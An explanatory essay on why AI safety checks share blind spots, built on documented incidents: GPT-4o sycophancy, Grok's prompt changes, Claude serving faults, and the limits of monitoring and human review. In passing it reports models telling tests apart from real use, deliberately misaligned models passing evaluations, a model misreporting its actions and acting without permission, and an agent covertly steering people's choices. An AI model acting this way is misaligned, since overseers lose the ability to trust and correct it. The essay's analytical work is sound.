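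Checks can also share something other than a model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader and found that they erred in the same places. Perhaps both took the marking instructions too literally, or the human markers followed unwritten conventions. *SAGE* (2026) adds shared infrastructure and shared lists of forbidden content, and shows that a common cause sets a minimum for the joint miss rate. Suppose a flaw in the company's policy defeats every filter on 2% of dangerous requests, and each filter independently misses 10% of the rest. Three filters together miss 2.1%, and adding a fourth lowers this only to 2.01%, a much smaller improvement than correcting the policy would bring.

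A model that behaves differently when tested can defeat several evaluations at once, even if they use different questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Researchers have in effect seeded whole faulty models by deliberately training models to be misaligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish such models from normal ones. It also describes how AI agents now generate test data and environments, and summarise and analyse the results. If the same model does all this work, one weakness can affect the test, its interpretation and the system under test.

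### Measuring the overlap

The most direct way to estimate the correlation is to run both checks on the same seeded faults. In a hypothetical test with 200 seeded faults, each check misses 20, including 11 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 11/200 = 5.5%. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss an average of two faults, or 1%. The formula gives ρ = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. The second check has to run on all 200 faults, including those the first caught. In normal operation it receives only the faults the first missed, so the team cannot tell whether it misses faults because it is weak or because those faults are hard to catch.

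The share of faults caught is best measured separately for each kind of fault. In the hazard-testing study with the radiation therapists, every physicist who reviewed plans with missing slices in the scans overlooked the error. This result suggests that the clinic needs a program to count the slices, whereas an average over all errors would suggest that another physicist might help.

Capture-recapture is also misleading when two AI checks share many mistakes. Their lists overlap because both checks catch the same faults, so the formula underestimates the total number of faults. A team that compares two language-model reviewers this way may get its lowest estimate of missed faults when the reviewers are most alike.

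Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement 10 times, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The contradictions prove a joint error rate of at least 6%, but the other 4 shared errors look like correct agreement. A low number of contradictions is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for models trained to be consistent.

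## Where did the checks fail in documented incidents?

Published incidents show what happened to real faults, rather than ones planted to test how well a check works, but they cover only the faults that got through, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. They are most informative when a company lists the checks it ran and what each one showed, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. xAI's public statements about its chatbot Grok give much less detail, which makes it hard to settle disagreements about what caused its failures.

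### A training change that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training, where the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

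In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal and user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both signals are unchanged, but the model learns to flatter with the second set of weights. An analyst who assessed each change in a separate row might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

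The update then met four checks.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
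| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not reached the people who approved updates. The company had evaluations for deception and invented facts but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

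The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The account doesn't say who made the decision. The choice was less obviously careless than it may sound now, since nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and some testers were more worried about tone and style.

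Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days' exposure could affect many people.

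OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model earlier.

### Prompt changes that went round review

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. Somebody changed its prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa (The Decoder, 2025).

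xAI had a code review for prompt changes, but in the company's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the review "was circumvented in this incident". Nobody can tell from this whether the reviewers would have objected. The fault doesn't fit the definition of an escape very well, because the check never ran. An analyst should therefore record whether the software *forces* every change through review, as well as whether a review exists.

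xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised further controls on what employees could change. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on them. The Decoder notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February as well. The company therefore already had evidence that its prompt controls were weak.

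In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, restored instructions the company had stopped using. The instructions were to reply "just like a human", keep the conversation engaging, and reflect the tone and context of the post being answered. If a thread already contained hate speech, they encouraged Grok to continue in the same way.

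Staff noticed the replies the next morning and disabled Grok on X that afternoon, after about 16 hours. They looked for the cause by running *ablations*, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They then deleted the old instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the replies. xAI said it had also added monitoring and new pre-release steps.

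We don't know what the earlier checks showed. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked xAI whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why it released the updates. xAI didn't answer that question in its public explanation.

Sources give different explanations of where the fault entered. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a change in the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to News From The States, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that his team had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. In August the company's head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", according to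 Jewish Insider.

These explanations would place the fault at the prompt, training or deployment stage, and a fault at each stage would need a different check. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, which makes the model alone a less likely cause. But the explanations could all be partly right if the model had learned hateful material and the instructions made it more likely to repeat it.

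Publishing Grok's prompts helped outsiders notice the change in early July, but it can't reveal instructions that a program adds later unless the company publishes those too.

### Serving faults that evaluations did not show

Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of computer chip. In August and September 2025, three mistakes introduced after training, in the software around the models, made some answers worse. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, gives the details.

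| Fault | Effect | When Anthropic acted |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, the system sent some short requests to servers meant for very long ones | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and up to 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing from 4 September |
| From 25 August, some servers had a wrong setting | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed the change on 2 September |
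| From 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates), new code for choosing words triggered a hidden compiler bug | The system sometimes left out the most likely next word | Reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

An early workaround masked the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they worked around it. They later traced the problem to some calculations using 16-bit numbers and others using 32-bit numbers. Probabilities such as 0.4512 and 0.4509 become equal in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens first.

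In August the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Under certain conditions, that method could give completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, monitors performance, has engineers try the system, and releases the change to a small group. The company says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also relied too much on *noisy* evaluations, whose results vary by chance.

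A rough calculation shows how easily noise could hide the routing fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and misrouting spoils half of the answers that would have been correct. At the initial rate, the expected score falls by

0.008 × 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.0032, or about 0.3 percentage points.

The standard deviation between runs could be as large as √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice a drop of 0.3 points. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 6.4 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test questions passed through the faulty live system.

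The average over all requests also hid how unevenly the fault affected people. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have their next message sent there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

Nobody at Anthropic appears to have overruled a clear warning in this incident. Users began complaining in early August, but staff couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from ordinary dissatisfaction. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system divided work among servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

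Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Afterwards it added a test for unexpected characters, built evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Two accounts from 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained another decline in quality, describing three changes to the product around the model.

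On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long thinking periods could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight drop in quality, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for much shorter waits. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, and Anthropic first responded by making the setting more visible. Most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

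A change on 26 March contained an ordinary programming mistake. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made earlier choices. The mistake passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most of these checks probably missed it because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

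After finding the bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. When given all the relevant code, the newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a useful test on a real bug, but a detection rate can't be estimated from one case, and the account gives no false alarm rate.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline in quality. In a later investigation, staff removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code,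 and release changes gradually when they might reduce quality.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious fault, but gives unusually good evidence of how a reward can affect several generations of models. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't.

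After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Staff were not especially alarmed, and the increase alone probably did not warrant alarm.

Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without it. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks reusing model-written answers as training examples reinforced it.

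OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction reduces the effect, but users can remove it. The search for affected data also needed care because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

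### How often does a failure raise no alarm?

These accounts come from three companies. Bajaj labelled a wider set of 36 public incidents, drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company accounts and press reports. Nineteen of them (53%) were silent failures, meaning no monitor raised an alert.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
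| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Integration, such as out-of-date retrieved documents | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Evaluation, where the measurement itself is inadequate | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced supplier update | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |

How easily a failure is found seems to depend more on what the system outputs than on which part broke. An overloaded server usually returns an error, so the failure is easy to find. Anthropic's serving faults were also in the infrastructure, but they took weeks to find because the servers kept returning fluent text.

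Bajaj's term for the underlying problem is *evaluation blindness*. The system is failing, but every measurement in use gives a value that would be normal for a working system. For a system in state s with measurements M₁ to Mₙ, Bajaj defines detectability as

δ(s) = 1 if at least one Mᵢ(s) is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise.

Even if people watch the existing dashboard closely, a failure with δ = 0 stays undetected until somebody adds a measurement, reviews the outputs directly or notices the harm.

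Bajaj then asks what δ would be if the team used every measurement that the system's available signals allow. If δ would still be 0, the blindness is *structural*, and the team needs a different kind of evidence, such as separately collected human judgements. If δ would become 1, the blindness is *incidental*, because a known monitor could have detected the failure but nobody had installed it. For example, a company that never scans its chatbot's answers for personal data has incidental blindness to leaks that such a scan would catch.

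The distinction between structural and incidental faults is useful for deciding what to build, but it depends on what counts as an available signal. Bajaj calls the TRL bug structural, although a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published formula. If written specifications count, that bug becomes incidental. Most of the faults in the company accounts also become incidental, since engineers could have counted strange characters or tested a resumed session beforehand, but they didn't yet know which of many possible tests they needed.

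GPT-4o fits the definition less well. The automatic measurements looked normal, but some testers sensed that something was wrong. If their impressions count as a measurement, δ was arguably 1 before launch, and the failure was in how people responded to those impressions.

The 53% figure is also very uncertain. Bajaj alone labelled the full set. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% range would be about 37% to 68%. For model drift, where two of the four incidents were silent, it would be about 15% to 85%. The sample is far from random, because courts and regulators mostly deal with severe cases. Failures that an alert catches within minutes rarely become public, which probably makes the silent share too high. On the other hand, failures that nobody has discovered are missing from the sample.

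Classification also affects the result. Bajaj defines evaluation failures as silent, so all five counted as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. The set also includes the British Post Office's Horizon software, which was an accounting system, not an AI system. People trusted its faulty accounts, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices.

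Similar caution applies to the detection times. The medians for infrastructure and evaluation failures, 2 and 720 hours, differ by a factor of 360, not the "six orders of magnitude" Bajaj describes. Some classes contain only four or five incidents, so one more could change the median considerably.

### Missing checks, poor measurements and overruled warnings

The company accounts describe several problems, sometimes in the same incident. "Unknown" in this table means the public evidence is inconclusive.

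| Incident | Missing check | Check that measured the wrong thing | Warning that did not stop the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy evaluation | A/B test of what users liked | Testers' sense that something was off |
| Grok, May 2025 | A control that forced prompt changes through review | Unknown | The similar incident in February |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
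| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Continuous quality evaluations on live systems | Benchmarks too noisy to show small declines | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Broad evaluations for every prompt change | Staff use of versions that hid the bug | Test results and complaints about lower reasoning effort |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | A check for odd habits that the reward encouraged | The reward itself | The rise in creature words after GPT-5.1 |

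Missing checks are the easiest failures to fix after an incident, because developers then know what to test for. OpenAI added a sycophancy evaluation, and Anthropic added a test for foreign characters. Each should help catch a repeat of the fault that prompted it, but neither is likely to catch a new kind. Anthropic's plan to run evaluations continuously on live systems covers more kinds of fault, as long as the evaluations are sensitive enough.

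A check that measures the wrong thing is more dangerous than no check because it gives people a reason to go ahead. Without an A/B test, OpenAI would have had less evidence to weigh against the testers' unease. An analyst can look for this problem by asking what result a check would give if the fault were present. If a model flattered users, an A/B test would probably show that users liked it.

The companies clearly overruled only two of the warnings. OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort although its tests showed a small loss of quality. In other cases, Anthropic misread the complaints about its serving faults, and OpenAI judged the goblins unimportant. The GPT-4o case isn't enough to justify a rule such as "always follow the testers", because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned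 out to be fine. A company that records those cases can estimate its false alarm rate and decide how much weight to give a vague warning.

OpenAI did act on a warning in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was better than its predecessor at avoiding laziness but worse in two other ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). In April 2025 the company's deception evaluations did not normally block launches, so this looks like a real change in practice, though it doesn't prove that the sycophancy incident caused the change.

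### What company accounts cannot show

A company that writes about an incident already knows how it ended, so weak signals look stronger to it and it leaves out irrelevant ones. OpenAI mentions in its account that some testers thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off, but to judge that warning, a reader would also need to know how many testers there were and what they wrote before the launch.

The explanations of what caused these incidents are also hard to check. OpenAI suspects that user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but its account doesn't include an experiment that retrained the model without them. xAI has stronger evidence about the prompt's role because it tested which instructions affected Grok, but outsiders can't repeat those tests on the same system.

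Records written during an incident and later accounts can correct each other. In a 12 September entry in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had deployed measures against each cause and saw no ongoing issues. According to its later postmortem, the routing correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud until 16 September, and the company was still introducing it on Amazon's. The remaining effect may have been tiny, but someone using only the log would date the repair too early.

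Users can sometimes supply independent evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Her findings fit the symptoms Anthropic later described, although the company's account doesn't confirm all her claims. Such an audit can show that behaviour changed, but not which internal tests the company ran or who approved the change.

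Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that in September 2026 OpenAI published six further incidents and a framework for reporting such cases, and wrote that decisions about AI's development should rest on evidence that people outside the companies can examine. The framework covers how OpenAI itself will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. To calculate a detection rate, outsiders would also need to know which faults OpenAI's checks caught before release, including routine ones that never became incidents.

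## What do monitoring and human review catch after release?

In several of these incidents, somebody noticed the problem long before anyone fixed it. Users complained about Claude for weeks, and a researcher at OpenAI spotted the goblins about four months before the company removed the reward behind them. A monitor's alert stops a fault only if a series of other events follows. Dividing that series into five steps makes the weak point easier to find.

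| Step | What has to happen | How a hospital could lose a fault here |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The system records something that differs when the fault is present | Nobody stores the risk scores that doctors saw |
| Alert | A rule, a model or a person turns the signal into a warning | The alarm limit is too high |
| Attention | Somebody opens the warning and has time to read it | It is the fortieth warning of the shift |
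| Judgement | That person recognises the fault | The doctor trusts the wrong score |
| Repair | Somebody stops the effect or removes the cause in time | The supplier needs three weeks to change the model |

The share of faults that the whole series catches is the product of five shares:

caught = signal × alert × attention × judgement × repair

Each share counts only the faults that got through the previous step. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the series catches 0.9⁵, or 59%, of faults.

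### Faults that leave no usable signal

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with filters against requests about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A single setting, meant for internal use, had switched off both blocking and logging. That disabled two checks, the filter and the later review of whatever it flagged, so anyone looking for dangerous requests afterwards had to search the raw transcripts.

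Without an automatic signal, a company depends on people to report what went wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about medical devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. The share of near misses may be low because busy nurses have little reason to report them. The reports also don't include how often hospitals used the devices, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them.

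Sometimes a signal exists, but nobody can pick it out because a larger fault produces so many similar ones. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) showed this with an auditing task in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They generated invoices, purchase orders, bank statements and other documents for 120 fictional manufacturers. A system of AI agents processed a clean set for every company. For 100 of the companies, it also processed a second set with one planted error, such as a total that didn't add up, making 220 runs in all.

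The researchers knew of two defects in the system. One step treated every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The agents reported no errors in any run. The monitors examined the system's own records, such as how many fields it had filled in and how long each step took, rather than checking for wrong totals directly. Their findings were indistinguishable in clean and faulty runs. A purchase order that the system reads as an invoice has missing fields whether or not its total is right.

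The researchers then sorted the 10,453 findings by severity to decide which ones a person should investigate.

| What the monitor compared | Findings | Sent to a person | Main source of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within one run | 10,136 | 0 | The invoice template |
| One run with other runs | 97 | 23 | Runs with unusually incomplete data or unusual timing |
| Documents expected and processed | 220 | 220 | Hidden files that the test software counted by mistake |

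Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in the number of findings that people have to investigate. That is a measure of saved reading, and a filter that discarded everything would save even more. The invoice template was a real and serious defect, but its findings went to automatic tracking because the researchers had rated that monitor's output as marginal in advance. Most of what reached a person came from a quirk of the test software. (They acknowledge the quirk and give the result without those findings too, a 445-fold reduction.)

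Their measure of variation, the standard deviation of the number of findings per run divided by the mean, is more promising. For the invoice template it was about 1.0/45.7, or 0.02, which suggests a defect that affects every run in the same way. For the comparisons between runs it was 1.25, because most runs produced no findings and a few produced one or two. An engineer can calculate this without knowing which runs contain errors, but it does not show whether a finding matters.

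Boston and colleagues recommend that companies install monitoring early, because it can reveal such defects before anyone tries to detect smaller errors. They work at Reins AI and Veraitech and may have a commercial interest in that advice. Their evidence comes from synthetic documents and a single system whose main defects they already knew, but it does support the simple precaution of planting a few errors to see whether a monitor's output changes at all before relying on it.

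### When the outcome arrives weeks later

A hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate can check those predictions only once the outcomes are known. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four such systems, which together made about 1.8 million predictions, in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Kopanitsa excluded systems that were retrained or adjusted during that time, so any change in performance had to come from the patients, the data or the way staff worked.

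The study used two measures of quality. *AUROC* measures ranking. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. *Calibration* concerns whether the risks themselves are right, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. To measure it, a statistician fits a line to the logarithms of the odds:

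log odds of the actual outcome = a + b × log odds of the prediction

The slope b should be 1. If it is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences between patients.

| System | AUROC before release, in the first six months, later | Slope before release, in the first six months, later | Usual wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
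| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In systems A and B, the slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months, while ranking barely changed. By the later period, A's slope was 0.71, so if the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differed by a factor of only about five (10^0.71).

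This matters because staff act on the predicted risk, not on the ranking. Suppose a model predicts risks of 10%, 20% and 40% for three groups of patients whose real risks are 5%, 10% and 20%. The order is still right, so AUROC doesn't fall. But a ward that calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk reaches 20% will call one for patients whose real risk is 10%. It will make many more unnecessary calls than it planned, and the doctors may start to ignore them.

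Ranking later fell in all four systems, though only slightly in C. System D differed from the others in the first six months, when its ranking fell by 0.03 while its calibration slope was still close to 1. A hospital would have been slow to notice D's decline if it monitored only calibration, and slow to notice the problems in A and B if it monitored only ranking.

The wait for outcomes delays detection further. Suppose system D starts to go wrong on 1 January and the hospital reviews its performance by calendar month. Patients scanned on 31 January don't have a 30-day outcome until 2 March, so the first complete report on January appears in March. At D's average volume, it would have made about 6,000 to 7,500 more predictions by then.

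Some signals are available immediately. Kopanitsa found that calibration tended to be worse when more of a model's inputs, such as recent blood pressure readings or laboratory results, were missing or late. These changes came before or alongside the decline in calibration. Shifts in patients' demographics had a much weaker association with it. Staff can't tell from a count of missing inputs that a prediction is wrong, but they can see the same day that the model has less information than it had in testing.

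Four systems in one organisation are a small sample, and missing data and poor calibration could have a common cause. The outcomes are also hard to interpret. If a doctor responds to a high risk score and prevents the patient from deteriorating, the score looks like a false alarm in the records. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from staff using the scores well.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 reviews

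AI companies' monitors for their internal agents produce far more alerts than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiled figures from Anthropic's public reports. Automatic monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of these, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

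The two weekly figures come from different Anthropic documents, so they may not cover the same traffic. The technology blog rud.is (2026), which discusses Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, also gives the figure of about 50. It adds that a second automatic stage removes false positives before AI control researchers read what remains. Some agent use is not monitored, so it is not included in these reviews.

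OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, and no real session triggered the highest level. The moderate alerts amount to between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions, which fits the range Pistillo and colleagues give. Many of them came from deliberate tests by OpenAI, so the share of ordinary work that reached a reviewer was even smaller.

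Reviewing so few flags can be reasonable, because most may be false and reading them all would take reviewers' time away from the serious ones. The result depends on how well the automatic stage chooses which flags staff see. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 weekly flags are real problems. If staff picked 50 flags at random, they would find about one real problem every 20 weeks. A perfect filter would give them 50 real problems every week, but the other 50 would still go unread for lack of time.

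OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of behaviour that employees notice without help. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would be a more independent check, but it works poorly for rare problems. If staff read 300 random sessions and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% could still contain a problem, which would be 500,000 out of 50 million sessions.

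Hospitals have known for longer that people stop responding when there are too many alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which doctors accepted fewer alerts as the number of repeated alerts grew, and doctors performing colonoscopies became less responsive to a computer's prompts over a series of procedures. In a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, the share of warnings that were correct fell over time. Such a decline probably also makes staff pay less attention to warnings, because they learn from experience how often one is worth reading. Sorting alerts helps, but in one case fewer alerts reached physicians because somebody else took on the work.

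### Reviewers who accept a wrong answer

Reviewers who have time to check a model's output can still accept its errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some also saw image-based explanations of the model's answers. These could in principle help a doctor notice that the model had used the wrong evidence, but they did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

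*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) gives a similar result for drug doses. In a computer-based experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation. The AI suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no further effect. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether the explanations affected their choices, so a hospital can't use such ratings to tell whether explanations influence its doctors.

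Neither experiment reproduces a normal working day, when doctors can examine the patient and ask a colleague. But both give good reason not to list a doctor's review in a table as if it were independent of the model, because once doctors have seen the model's answer, their mistakes become correlated with its mistakes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one possible remedy, selectively withholding AI recommendations.

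People who audit AI systems can have the same problem. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. With help, the success rate of their attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they frequently accepted the AI's assessment of what had gone wrong, and its draft report, with little change. This is harmless if the drafts are right, but if they are wrong, the audit has found more failures and lost some of the human judgement used to interpret them.

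This matters for Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews because AI summarises the flagged material before anyone reads it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent secretly favoured. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agent influenced people, since they might often have chosen the same option without it.

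### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024 Penda added a button to its medical record software that sent a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024.

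The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). It classed 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so potentially harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 cases. They did not act on the advice in the other 48, which amounts to a detection rate of about 42%.

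The tool also found risks that clinicians had missed. In 118 visits, its advice led them to reduce a risk that was already present in their first notes. The detailed results show that the risk was fully removed in 67 of these visits and partly removed in 51, although the paper's abstract describes it as fully removed in all 118. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

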